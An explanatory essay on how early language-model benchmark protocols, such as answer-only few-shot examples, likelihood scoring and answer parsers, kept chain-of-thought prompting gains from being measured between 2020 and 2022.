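# How direct-answer benchmark protocols kept reasoning prompts from being tested

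## How a benchmark score is produced

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions with known answers. Researchers put the questions to a model, grade its answers and publish the share it got right as a measure of some ability, such as arithmetic or general knowledge. Developers use these scores to compare models, and the scores also influence the direction of the field. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) write that "benchmarks orient AI" in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*.

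For about two years after OpenAI presented its GPT-3 model in May 2020, researchers mostly ran benchmarks with direct-answer prompts, whose format leads the model to answer at once. A reasoning prompt leads the model to first write intermediate steps, now called a chain of thought. In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding the words "Let's think step by step" raised one version of GPT-3's score on the arithmetic benchmark MultiArith from 17.7% to 78.7%, without retraining the model.

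Written reasoning has since become routine. Developers now train reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought without being asked. Such models were still new in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt. This makes it odder that reasoning prompts went untested for so long, since a short phrase is easy to try. Whether the testing procedure helps explain the delay depends on how a benchmark produces a model's score.

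### What a language model does with a prompt

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given an input text, called the prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one (always the most probable, in Kojima and colleagues' setup), adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the software stops it.

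The original GPT-3 was a base model, which OpenAI had trained only to continue text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced it, describes it as doing tasks "simply by predicting what comes next". A base model may well continue a bare question with more questions, so an evaluator has to write a prompt whose natural continuation is an answer. Brown and colleagues usually did this by placing solved examples before the test question, a method called few-shot prompting. They typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted within the model's limit of 2,048 tokens. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction or a question but no solved examples. Developers later trained some models further to follow requests, and these instruction-tuned models handle plain questions much better. The GPT-3 version in the MultiArith result,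 text-davinci-002, was one of them.

The running example is a small problem: "A box holds 4 rows of 6 eggs. 5 break. How many are left?" The direct reply is "19". The reasoned reply is "4 x 6 = 24 eggs. 24 - 5 = 19. The answer is 19." In a multiple-choice version, the options are (A) 24, (B) 19, (C) 29 and (D) 11. A solver that stops after the multiplication gets option A.

### Four choices between model and score

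Free text is hard to grade automatically. "19", "nineteen" and "there are 19 eggs left" are all correct, but a program that compares strings will accept only one of them. Drawing on three years of running a widely used evaluation library, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe what they call the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. The best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, they write, are the models being tested. Human graders are slow and expensive. Evaluators have therefore tended to restrict answers to forms that simple code can check, and four settings determine how restricted the answers are.

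One is the prompt template, the fixed text and layout into which the software inserts each question. For the eggs it might read "Q: [question] A: The answer is". After those last words, a model is more likely to continue with a number than with a worked calculation, so this is a direct-answer prompt, although nothing in it forbids reasoning. Layout alone can change a score substantially. Biderman and colleagues ran the base model GPT-NeoX-20B on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of easy science questions, in two common formats. It scored 72.4% in a fill-in format and 26.5% in the format of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, about what guessing among four options would give. On related tests, they examined the model's outputs and traced its chance-level scores to a failure to follow the MMLU format.

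The evaluator also needs a scoring rule. In likelihood scoring, the software gives the model the egg question, measures the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation, and counts the item as correct if B scores highest, so the model never writes anything. Brown and colleagues scored their multiple-choice tasks this way. In generation scoring, the model writes a reply and a program grades it, often by exact match, which accepts only the reference answer, sometimes after light clean-up. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), likelihood scoring remains more common for base models because they often fail to answer in a clean format, while exact match is standard for models with further training.

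Generation scoring also depends on when the software stops the model. An output-token limit caps the length of the reply, and a stop sequence is a string, often a line break, that ends the output when it appears. Kojima and colleagues allowed 128 tokens for most models and 256 for Google's PaLM. For every model except the instruction-tuned GPT-3 versions, they also used "Q:" as a stop sequence, because without it the models went on to invent and answer more questions. Neither setting has much effect on a reply of "19", but cutting off the reasoned reply after its first sentence would leave 24 as the last number. Short limits also save money. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated that a chain of thought costs about ten times as much to run as a direct answer, and that it improves results on many benchmarks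 by as much as a more than ninefold increase in training compute would. They based these estimates on other researchers' published results and did not place high confidence in any single figure.

Last, an answer parser extracts the final answer from the model's output. The parser that Kojima and colleagues used for arithmetic took the first number it found, so "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375. The same rule would return 4 for the reasoned egg reply. They avoided this problem by prompting the model twice. The first prompt ended in "Let's think step by step" and elicited the reasoning. The second prompt contained the question, the reasoning, and the words "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". They ran the parser only on the model's reply to the second prompt.

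The famous phrase was one part of a redesigned procedure. Adding it to a likelihood-scored test would have produced no reasoning steps, because the model writes nothing in such a test. An evaluator who kept a single prompt and a parser that took the first number as the answer would have marked much sound reasoning as wrong. As the researcher Nathan Lambert writes in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, "a score is a property of the whole system". Researchers seldom chose these settings from scratch. Biderman and colleagues observe that many works trace their method of prompted evaluation to the GPT-3 paper. That paper documented much of its procedure but came without code.

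### Why written steps can help

GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of neural network that passes its input through a fixed stack of layers (96 in the largest version) to produce each token. Any calculation needed for the first token of the answer has to happen in one pass through those layers. To answer the egg problem directly, the model has to do both the multiplication and the subtraction in that pass. In the reasoned reply, it writes 24 first, which becomes part of its input, so it only has the subtraction left to do.

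Earlier proofs showed that a standard transformer that answers immediately cannot solve certain simple-looking problems, such as checking whether a path connects two points in a network. Building on these proofs, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that intermediate tokens extend what the model can compute. A few tokens add little, but a number that grows in proportion to the input adds a clear new ability, under standard conjectures of complexity theory. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. With no bound on the steps, it can simulate any Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that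 the construction uses the written tokens to record the machine's state and memory.

These theorems concern what some transformer, with suitable weights, could compute as problems grow longer. They do not establish that GPT-3 used its steps this way, and the egg problem is small enough that a good model may well solve it in one pass. More direct evidence comes from experiments in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, where Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested two controls on school mathematics problems. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as direct answering, which suggests that the content of the steps matters and that they have to come before the answer. The result with the dots fits *Pause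 Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025), which distinguishes the extra parallel computation that filler tokens allow from the longer sequential computation a model can do by reading its own output.

### The result and its dates

MultiArith consists of 600 word problems, most of them about 30 words long, that take more than one calculation. Changing the prompt raised text-davinci-002's correct answers from roughly 106 to roughly 472. The baseline prompt ended in "The answer (arabic numerals) is". Kojima and colleagues still found a large gain when they used the plainer "The answer is", with accuracy of 22.7% without reasoning and 79.3% with it. The wording of the added text also mattered, since accuracy was 74.5% with "Let's think about this logically" but 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!"

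Scores on other benchmarks changed far less. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, the score rose from 58.8% to 62.1%, and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, almost all of the apparent gain from the reasoning prompt came from the wording of the baseline. The reasoning prompt appeared to raise the score from 12.7% to 54.8%, but with the plainer answer phrase the model scored 54.3% without any reasoning and 52.3% with it.

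The 61-point gap on MultiArith was measured on text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained on data running up to June 2021. Nobody could have tested that model in 2020, so the gap does not show how much the first GPT-3 would have gained from reasoning prompts. Kojima and colleagues also found that reasoning prompts helped the largest original GPT-3 model, which is the more relevant comparison for the early period.

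The main dates are these:

- **May 2020:** Brown and colleagues publish the GPT-3 paper.
- **July 2020:** Users get GPT-3 to work through tasks in steps, as in the forum post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*.
- **January 2022:** Wei and colleagues publish the chain-of-thought paper, whose few-shot examples include written steps.
- **May 2022:** Kojima and colleagues publish the zero-shot version.
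- **November 2022:** Liang and colleagues release HELM, an evaluation suite that runs many benchmarks on many models in the same way.

HELM is among the best-documented examples of direct-answer testing, but it appeared ten months after the chain-of-thought paper. Liang and colleagues cite that paper, acknowledge that such prompts could certainly produce stronger results, and leave them to future work. HELM is therefore good evidence that direct-answer testing continued after the discovery. The relevant evidence for why the discovery came late is instead the testing that researchers did in 2020 and 2021.

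## Few-shot examples that show only the answer

Much of the testing in 2020 and 2021 followed the few-shot procedure that Brown and colleagues used for GPT-3. For each test question, they drew K solved examples at random from the benchmark's training set, the data that developers may use to teach a model, and separated them with one or two line breaks. LAMBADA and StoryCloze, two story-completion tests, had no training set, so the examples came from the development set, which researchers use to adjust settings before the final test.

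The examples largely determine what the reply looks like. In this procedure, each example consisted of a question and its reference answer, with nothing in between.

### A pattern fifty examples long

The effect is easiest to see in arithmetic. Brown and colleagues made up ten types of problem, generated 2,000 problems of each type and put 50 solved examples in each few-shot prompt. Cut down to two examples, and with slashes for the line breaks, a prompt for two-digit multiplication looks like this:

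> Q: What is 31 times 17? / A: 527 / Q: What is 24 times 42? / A: 1008 / Q: What is 95 times 45? / A:

The correct continuation is 4275. The full prompt already contains fifty examples in which "A:" is followed by a number, a line break and a new question, so another bare number is by far the most natural continuation. A reply that began "95 times 40 is 3800" would break the pattern.

The paper's appendix prints a sample for each of 51 task formats, and none shows any intermediate steps, even where a person might well write some down. In a sample from DROP, a reading test, a passage describes a missionary who travelled to New France in 1625 and went back to France for a few years in 1629. The question is how many years he stayed before going back, and the completion is only "4". The prompts for two other benchmarks open with a heading that presents them as an exam with an answer key, a kind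 of document in which bare answers are normal.

Brown and colleagues had good evidence that examples set the length and form of a reply. When they gave GPT-3 the first sentence of a proposed news article, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote responses to it. With three earlier articles in the prompt, it reliably wrote short articles, which averaged about 200 words in the main test, so it could write at length when the examples were long.

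Brown and colleagues measured this more exactly on LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage. The ordinary layout doesn't indicate that the sentence should end after one word, so a language model also gives probability to longer continuations. They therefore turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank questions, in which a sentence such as "Alice went to visit her friend" ends in a blank, followed by an arrow and the missing word. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples in the ordinary layout and 86.4% with several examples in the new one. They wrote that the examples allow the model to infer "that a completion of exactly one word is desired".

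The layout alone did not produce that ten-point gain, because the number of examples changed too. With a single example in the fill-in-the-blank layout, GPT-3 scored 72.5%, worse than with none. Brown and colleagues suggest that the models need several examples to recognise the pattern. The smallest model's score fell by almost 20 points in the few-shot setting. Still, it is hard to argue that OpenAI's researchers overlooked the format, because they had found that examples could get a large model to write exactly one word and had used this to raise its score.

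### What the researchers adjusted

They also tried several values of K, the number of examples in the prompt, on the development set where there was a separate one, and ran the best on the test set. More examples usually helped, but not always. They replaced labels such as 0 and 1 with more meaningful words such as "True" and "False". For multiple-choice questions, they corrected the options' probabilities in one of two ways, whichever did better on the development set. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, they tried several phrasings, but none did well, and GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance.

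All of this changed the question, the number of examples, the labels or the scoring, but did not add a step between question and answer. The reason was probably practical. A training set already pairs each question with a reference answer, so a program can assemble a prompt from it without anyone writing new text, but few of these datasets would have contained worked solutions. Because Brown and colleagues normally drew new examples for each test question, they would have needed solutions for a large pool of training questions, or else a small fixed set to use every time. The second option was open to them, since they did use a fixed set of examples for two benchmarks.

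### Room in the context window

Limited space may be another reason. The examples, the test question and the reply all had to fit within GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens, so including working in the examples would have left room for fewer of them.

The egg problem illustrates how much adding reasoning reduces the number of examples that fit in the window. Brown and colleagues put the average at about 0.7 words per token, so the window holds roughly 1,430 words. With its "Q:", its "A:" and the answer "19", the egg question is 17 words long, which leaves room for 83 examples of that length and the test question. Replacing "19" with the reasoned reply, which is 15 words long if each number and symbol counts as a word, brings the item to 31 words. This cuts the number of examples by nearly half, to 45, if the window must also hold the test question and a reasoned reply to it.

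Even 45 is close to the 50 examples that Brown and colleagues used for arithmetic, and their problems were shorter. "Q: What is 95 times 45? A: 4275" is eight words, so fifty such examples take up less than a third of the window. Suppose each answer had instead read "95 times 40 is 3800. 95 times 5 is 475. 3800 plus 475 is 4275." Fifty worked examples, plus the test question and a worked reply, would come to about 1,120 words and would still fit. These estimates are rough because numbers often use more tokens than ordinary words, but the margin is wide.

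Space was much tighter on benchmarks with long passages. QuAC, in which each question comes with an encyclopedia-style text and earlier questions about it, left room for only five examples. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tests, Brown and colleagues stopped at 32 examples per task because more would not reliably fit. If 32 examples fill the window, each takes about 64 tokens, and adding as much working as the egg problem needs would cut the number to about 24. That still looks like enough, because GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat the overall SuperGLUE score of BERT-Large, an older and much smaller model trained on the tasks themselves.

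The limited context window therefore explains little about why examples showed only the answer in arithmetic, one of the areas where written steps later helped most. It better explains why they did so in reading tests, and perhaps why people generally kept examples short.

### What the arithmetic scores measured

GPT-3 had to produce the exact answer to score a point. With 50 examples in the prompt, it got these results:

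| Type of problem | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 48 plus 76 | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 34 minus 53 | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 556 plus 497 | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 509 minus 488 | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 9923 plus 617 | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 65360 plus 16204 | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 24 times 42 | 29.2% |
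| Combined operations on three one-digit numbers | 6+(4*8) | 21.3% |

Without its words, the egg problem is (4*6)-5, the type of question in the last row. GPT-3 almost never failed at adding or subtracting two-digit numbers, yet it failed almost four times out of five when it had to combine two operations on one-digit numbers. Brown and colleagues did not test one-digit multiplication separately, so the multiplications may have caused the trouble. But a model that gets 29.2% of two-digit products right can presumably do most one-digit multiplications. More likely, the model failed because it had to find the intermediate result and use it without writing it down.

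The errors in longer sums are consistent with this. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3's wrong answers often came from mistakes such as not carrying a "1". In 556 plus 497, the units add up to 13, so a 1 carries into the tens column, and a model that drops it gets 1043 instead of 1053. A person doing the sum on paper writes the small 1 above the next column. GPT-3 had nowhere to write it, and because it writes numbers from left to right, it had to account for the carries before producing the digits that depend on them.

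Brown and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-3 was calculating or had memorised the answers from its training text, so they took the missing carries as a sign of real calculation. They also searched the training text for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. Direct answers were enough to show that GPT-3 could do some arithmetic that it had not simply looked up.

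GPT-3's answer-only arithmetic scores are limited evidence of how well it could have done by writing out its working, because they depended heavily on the prompt. On combined operations, GPT-3 got 9.75% with no examples, 14.3% with one and 21.3% with fifty. On two-digit multiplication, its score rose from 19.8% with none to 29.2% with fifty. Brown and colleagues concluded that adapting to the task, or at least recognising it, mattered for getting the sums right. Since fifty examples showing only the answer more than doubled the combined-operations score, 21.3% is a poor estimate of the model's limit.

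Written steps would probably have helped more on some of these tests than on others, though it is hard to say how much. For many of the combined operations, they would have left GPT-3 with two small calculations of a kind it could already do, so a large gain seems likely. The gain on multiplication is less clear, because the steps for 95 times 45 end with 3800 plus 475, and GPT-3 got only about a quarter of four-digit additions right. Even with a correct method, it could still have reached a wrong answer, unless the round numbers made that addition easier or the examples also showed how to add column by column.

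### How the format spread

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) says that since the GPT-3 paper, researchers have mainly evaluated large language models through prompts, largely because this lets them run many tasks without training the model on each one. Later papers changed some details of the GPT-3 procedure but kept the short answers, and several explained why. Of the Gopher, Chinchilla, OPT and HELM evaluations, only Gopher's came out before the chain-of-thought paper. The other three are evidence of why the format lasted.

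In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) tested Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters (GPT-3 had 175 billion), on 152 tasks. They chose tasks they could score from the probability the model assigned to a fixed text, and called this "a general interface that supports the probing of knowledge and reasoning capabilities". For MMLU's exam questions, they put five examples in the prompt, each with the correct option and no explanation. Gopher averaged 60.0%, far above GPT-3's 43.9%, but it scored 23.7% on high school mathematics and 25.0% on abstract algebra, about what guessing among four options would give. Some much smaller models in the same family did slightly better.

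Rae and colleagues drew two conclusions from results like these. The first was that scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. Success with a better prompt would not contradict this, because the claim is about making models bigger. The second was that the results on mathematics and common sense suggest that the models "have limited reasoning capabilities". That goes further than the tests justify, since Gopher had no opportunity to write out any steps. A reader in December 2021 could easily have concluded that the model was the problem and had no reason to suspect the prompt.

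DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla, had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and about four times as much training data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports results on largely the same tasks "to allow for direct comparison", with the same evaluation details. This was sensible because the paper studied how to divide a fixed training budget between model size and data, and a new prompt for Chinchilla would have confounded the comparison. Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU and scored below Gopher in only four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

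The same paper reports that on RACE-h, a set of high school reading exams, Chinchilla scored 82.3% and GPT-3 scored 46.8%. According to a note under the table, the results are not comparable because the GPT-3 researchers used a different prompt format. Anyone who had added worked solutions to a standard benchmark would have had to attach the same note to their scores.

Zhang and colleagues stayed closest to GPT-3's evaluation when they tested OPT, a model that Meta built to match GPT-3 and share with other researchers. They used GPT-3's prompts, or in their words "their prompts and overall experimental setup", for 16 standard tasks, none of them arithmetic. They knew that the choice of prompt could change results greatly and unpredictably, but they decided not to address that problem and aimed only to evaluate their model "in existing settings". This is reasonable for a replication, but it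 carried a known weakness of the method from one paper to the next.

Even with carefully copied prompts, Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce GPT-3's published results on MultiRC, a reading test, when they ran GPT-3 itself through OpenAI's paid service. But they could run GPT-3 and their own model on the same prompts, and they did so for several tests of bias and hate speech that were not in the GPT-3 paper. A fair comparison with worked examples was therefore possible for anyone willing to pay for the extra runs, so the wish to compare models does not fully explain why Zhang and colleagues kept the old prompts.

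OPT's behaviour also shows why the examples mattered so much in base models. Zhang and colleagues found that OPT did not work well with plain instructions and tended to write a dialogue that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out. A bare request to reason might easily fail with such a model, and examples that contained reasoning were probably a more reliable way to make it reason.

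HELM copied GPT-3's protocol more loosely. Liang and colleagues adapted all their models by few-shot prompting "as pioneered by GPT-3" and preferred simple, generic prompts to "model-specific incantations". They used five examples and wrote that this number followed Brown and colleagues, although GPT-3's prompts had usually contained at least ten. In their sample multiple-choice prompt, each example ends in a single letter.

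GPT-3's procedure drew new examples for each question, but they used the same five throughout a benchmark and ran each experiment three times with a different draw. This removed most of the labour that writing worked solutions would have required in 2020. Fifteen solutions would have been enough for a reasoning version of any benchmark in the suite, and five for a single run.

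## Scoring by the probability of fixed answers

On benchmarks that used likelihood scoring, models never wrote a reply, so they could not have reasoned even with worked solutions in the prompt. Brown and colleagues scored GPT-3 this way on every task that gave it a choice of answers.

### From token probabilities to a score

For the egg problem, the options are 24, 19, 29 and 11. The software makes four copies of the prompt and adds one option to the end of each. It runs the model on each copy and looks up the probability that the model gave to each token of the option, given everything before that token. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole option. Programs add logarithms instead of multiplying, because a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small to store accurately. Samuel (2024), in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, repeated GPT-3's evaluation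 on a different kind of model and gives the formula for this sum. With q for the prompt and a₁ to aₙ for the tokens of option a, it is:

> log P(a | q) = log P(a₁ | q) + log P(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

A token that is certain has a log-probability of zero, and every other token has a negative one. Long options therefore tend to have lower sums than short ones, whether or not they are correct. For most tasks, Brown and colleagues corrected for this by dividing by the number of tokens:

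> score(a) = log P(a | q) ÷ n

The software picks the option with the highest score and checks it against the reference answer.

On three benchmarks, the science tests ARC and OpenBookQA and the reading test RACE, they used a different correction:

> score(a) = P(a | q) ÷ P(a | "Answer: ")

The denominator is the option's probability after "Answer: " or "A: " with no question before it. Some answers are likely after those words whatever the question, and the division removes that advantage. As EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* points out, Brown and colleagues gave no reason for dividing this way on only these three benchmarks, except that it raised scores. The division also requires an extra run of the model for each option.

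The two rules can disagree on the egg problem. The table uses invented log-probabilities and treats each number as one token. The last column is the logarithm of GPT-3's ratio, which is the first figure minus the second.

| Option | After the question | After "Answer:" alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) 24 | −1.2 | −5.0 | 3.8 |
| (B) 19 | −1.6 | −5.8 | 4.2 |
| (C) 29 | −3.0 | −6.1 | 3.1 |
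| (D) 11 | −3.4 | −5.2 | 1.8 |

Every option has one token, so dividing by length changes nothing, and the usual rule picks 24, the result of stopping after the multiplication. The ratio picks 19, because 24 was the more likely number to begin with. Length can also change the outcome. Suppose option B read "19 eggs" and the model gave "eggs" a log-probability of −0.2. B's sum would be −1.8, still worse than A's −1.2, but its average would be −0.9, so the redundant word would change the selected answer from wrong to right. According to *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, dividing by length often over-corrects in this way and favours longer answers. EleutherAI adds that the result depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so its evaluation library divides by bytes instead.

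The four options in the table also account for only about 59% of the probability. The rest goes to other continuations, and some, such as "nineteen", are also correct. *Surface Form Competition* describes how different wordings of one idea, such as "computer" and "PC", divide the probability between them, so that a correct option can lose. Its remedy resembles GPT-3's ratio and brought consistent gains on zero-shot prompts. But the problem may explain fewer errors than this suggests. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues found that more probability on the listed options does not always mean higher accuracy (*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*).

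Researchers put a good deal of work into the scoring rule. These corrections change how the software compares the options, but the option still comes straight after the question in all of them.

### Whole answers or letters

Brown and colleagues used what HELM calls the separate approach, in which the model sees only one option at a time. In the joint approach, the prompt lists all the options and the model chooses a letter. MMLU, the exam benchmark on which Gopher scored 60.0%, made the joint approach standard.

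Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected 15,908 questions in 57 subjects from sources such as practice exams. In their format, the egg problem would look like this, with slashes for the line breaks:

> The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about elementary mathematics. / A box holds 4 rows of 6 eggs. 5 break. How many are left? / (A) 24 (B) 19 (C) 29 (D) 11 / Answer:

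Few-shot prompts included up to five solved examples before the question, each ending in its answer letter. Every question in a subject used the same examples. The software then compared the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" and took the most probable one as the model's answer. Because each candidate is a single token, the joint approach avoids the problems with length and wording. It also takes only one query per question, while the separate approach takes one per option.

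Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a test that was simple to grade. They considered having models write their answers, which some researchers had proposed as the future of evaluation, but judged that generated text is "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and has no standard metric.

Some of the questions needed several steps. In one example from their paper, which uses invented units, 4 daps are worth 7 yaps, 5 yaps are worth 3 baps, and the task is to convert 42 baps into daps. A person would probably work out that 42 baps are 70 yaps, write that down, and then convert 70 yaps into 40 daps. The model has to do both conversions and find the letter next to 40 before it produces its first token.

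GPT-3 did badly on questions like this. Nine of its ten worst subjects were scientific or technical ones that emphasise mathematics or calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 picks up facts more readily than procedures. As evidence, they showed that it correctly completed a statement of the order of operations but continued "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. They may well be right about the model, but their test of the procedure also called for an immediate answer, so it could not distinguish a model that doesn't know a procedure from one that needs to write out the steps.

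### Where the steps would have to go

A chain of thought helps because the model can use its own earlier steps, but under likelihood scoring it doesn't generate any. If an evaluator added "Let's think step by step" to the end of the prompt, the software would measure how likely "19" is as the first word of an explanation. That probability is a poor guide to the model's answer, because explanations rarely start with the result.

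The difference is easier to see in symbols. A direct-answer test measures P(a | q), the probability that answer a comes immediately after question q. The probability of reaching the same answer by way of a chain of thought c is:

> P(a after reasoning | q) = the sum, over all possible chains c, of P(c | q) × P(a | q, c)

Each chain contributes according to how likely the model is to write it and how likely the answer is once the chain is there to read. Nobody can compute this sum exactly, since even a chain of twenty tokens has far too many possible versions. An evaluator can estimate it by having the model write N chains and averaging:

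> P(a after reasoning | q) ≈ [P(a | q, c₁) + P(a | q, c₂) + … + P(a | q, c_N)] ÷ N

In the invented table above, the model gave "19" a probability of about 0.20 straight after the question. Suppose it writes four chains of reasoning. Three reach "24 − 5 = 19", after which it gives "19" a probability of 0.95. The fourth contains an error, after which it gives "19" a probability of 0.05. The average is about 0.73. The model's weights are the same in both cases, but 0.73 can't be inferred from 0.20 and can only be measured by having the model generate text.

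Generating text takes much more computation than scoring it. A model can process all the tokens of an existing text in one run, but it needs a separate run for every token it writes. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) prints one model's replies to a competition mathematics question. The reply took 12 tokens when the opening of the answer was already written for the model, and 218 with a chain of thought. When the prompt requested only the final answer, it took 84, because the model wrote out some working anyway. At 218 tokens each, one chain for every question in MMLU's test set of 14,079 would come to about 3.1 million generated tokens, and ten chains per question to about 31 million, while likelihood scoring needs none. These totals are probably high, since chains for history questions would presumably be shorter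 and the egg problem needs only about twenty tokens.

### Scoring the options after a chain

An evaluator can combine the two methods by letting the model reason first and then scoring the options. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this with five reasoning models in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*. They gave each model its original prompt and its own reasoning, followed by "Answer:", and then compared the options' probabilities as in an ordinary test. This is close to the second prompt that Kojima and colleagues used in 2022.

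On MMLU, Qwen3-32B scored 78.4% by likelihood scoring without reasoning and 87.1% with this method. The other four models gained between 9.3 and 15.8 points. All five had learned to reason in training, so these gains are not an estimate of what GPT-3 would have gained. But they show that likelihood scoring can be used with reasoning if a separate step generates the chain first.

Jo and colleagues list some drawbacks. The method needs an additional run of the model, it may miss the probability of variants such as a letter in bold type, and the final answer sometimes differs from the one in the reasoning. It also loses most of the appeal of likelihood scoring, because the evaluator still has to generate the chain. Once a chain ends with "The answer is 19", the probabilities add little to what a reader can get from the text. Still, the techniques it needs were all available in 2020.

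### Explanations placed after the answer

Another way to include reasoning is to put it after the answer in each few-shot example, as Lampinen and colleagues did in 2022. An egg example would then read "19, because 4 × 6 = 24 and 24 − 5 = 19." This order works with likelihood scoring because the answer still comes straight after the question. The explanations in the examples can affect the model's choice, but the model's own explanation cannot, because it comes after the answer.

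Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, compared the two orders on tasks that involve reasoning about a text. SYNTH is an artificial test in which the model has to combine two statements, AdvHotpot asks questions about several passages, some of them misleading, and E-SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another. Each test had 250 questions. The models generated their answers, so the comparison isolates the order of answer and explanation from the scoring rule. These are the accuracies, in percent, for the original GPT-3 and for text-davinci-002, the later version in the MultiArith result:

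| Model and examples | SYNTH | AdvHotpot | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, answers only | 49.5 | 49.1 | 43.3 |
| GPT-3, explanation first | 47.1 | 54.1 | 40.4 |
| GPT-3, explanation after | 51.3 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| text-davinci-002, answers only | 72.0 | 77.7 | 69.1 |
| text-davinci-002, explanation first | 86.9 | 82.4 | 75.6 |
| text-davinci-002, explanation after | 81.1 | 77.2 | 69.4 |

For text-davinci-002, explaining first was better on all three tests. Explaining afterwards brought a clear gain only on SYNTH, where the explanations in the examples must have helped by themselves. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found no such benefit on school mathematics.

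Explaining first had no clear effect on the original GPT-3's scores. It helped on one test and hurt on two, and most of the differences were small compared with how much the scores varied between sets of examples. Ye and Durrett found similarly mixed results for OPT and for an earlier instruction-tuned model. Likelihood scoring therefore probably hid little from researchers in 2020 and 2021 on tasks like these, because the models of the time gained little from reasoning first. It is more likely to have hidden gains on MMLU's calculation-heavy subjects.

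### How far the scoring rule moves results

Several comparisons show that a model's score under likelihood scoring depends heavily on which version of the scoring rule the evaluator uses, even though the method involves no sampling and no judgement about wording.

Liang and colleagues tested six models in three ways: scoring each answer option separately, doing the same with a correction like GPT-3's ratio, and showing all the options together and having the model write the letter of its answer. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best ending for a text, OPT scored 79.1% with separate scoring, 54.8% with the correction and 30.2% when the options were shown together. Separate scoring without the correction was best for all six models on HellaSwag, which makes sense because the options are natural continuations of the text.

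On OpenBookQA, the best approach depended on the model. OPT scored 58.6% with the corrected separate approach and 30.9% with the joint one, while a model from Anthropic scored 55.8% and 69.6%, respectively. The two models were therefore nearly equal under the separate approach and almost 40 points apart under the joint one. Liang and colleagues wrote that this raises fundamental questions about whether testing every model the same way is fair.

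In 2023, users of a public ranking of open models noticed that Meta's LLaMA had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the software. The company, which ran the ranking, compared three programs that all claimed to measure MMLU. The original program compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM's program had the model write a letter, so the model got no credit if some other token was more probable. The third, EleutherAI's library, compared the probabilities of full answers, each made up of the letter and the text of the option. Some of the scores, in percent, were:

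| Model | Original: most probable letter | HELM: written letter | EleutherAI: full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon-40B ranks first under the full-answer rule and third under the other two. The programs also laid out their prompts slightly differently, so the scoring rule may not account for the whole gap. EleutherAI has since changed its library to match the original program.

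The first two columns are nearly the same because comparing the letters' probabilities and having the model write one letter both require the answer immediately after the question. Switching from likelihood scoring to generation scoring therefore doesn't help the model reason unless it also has room to write before answering and a prompt that leads it to do so.

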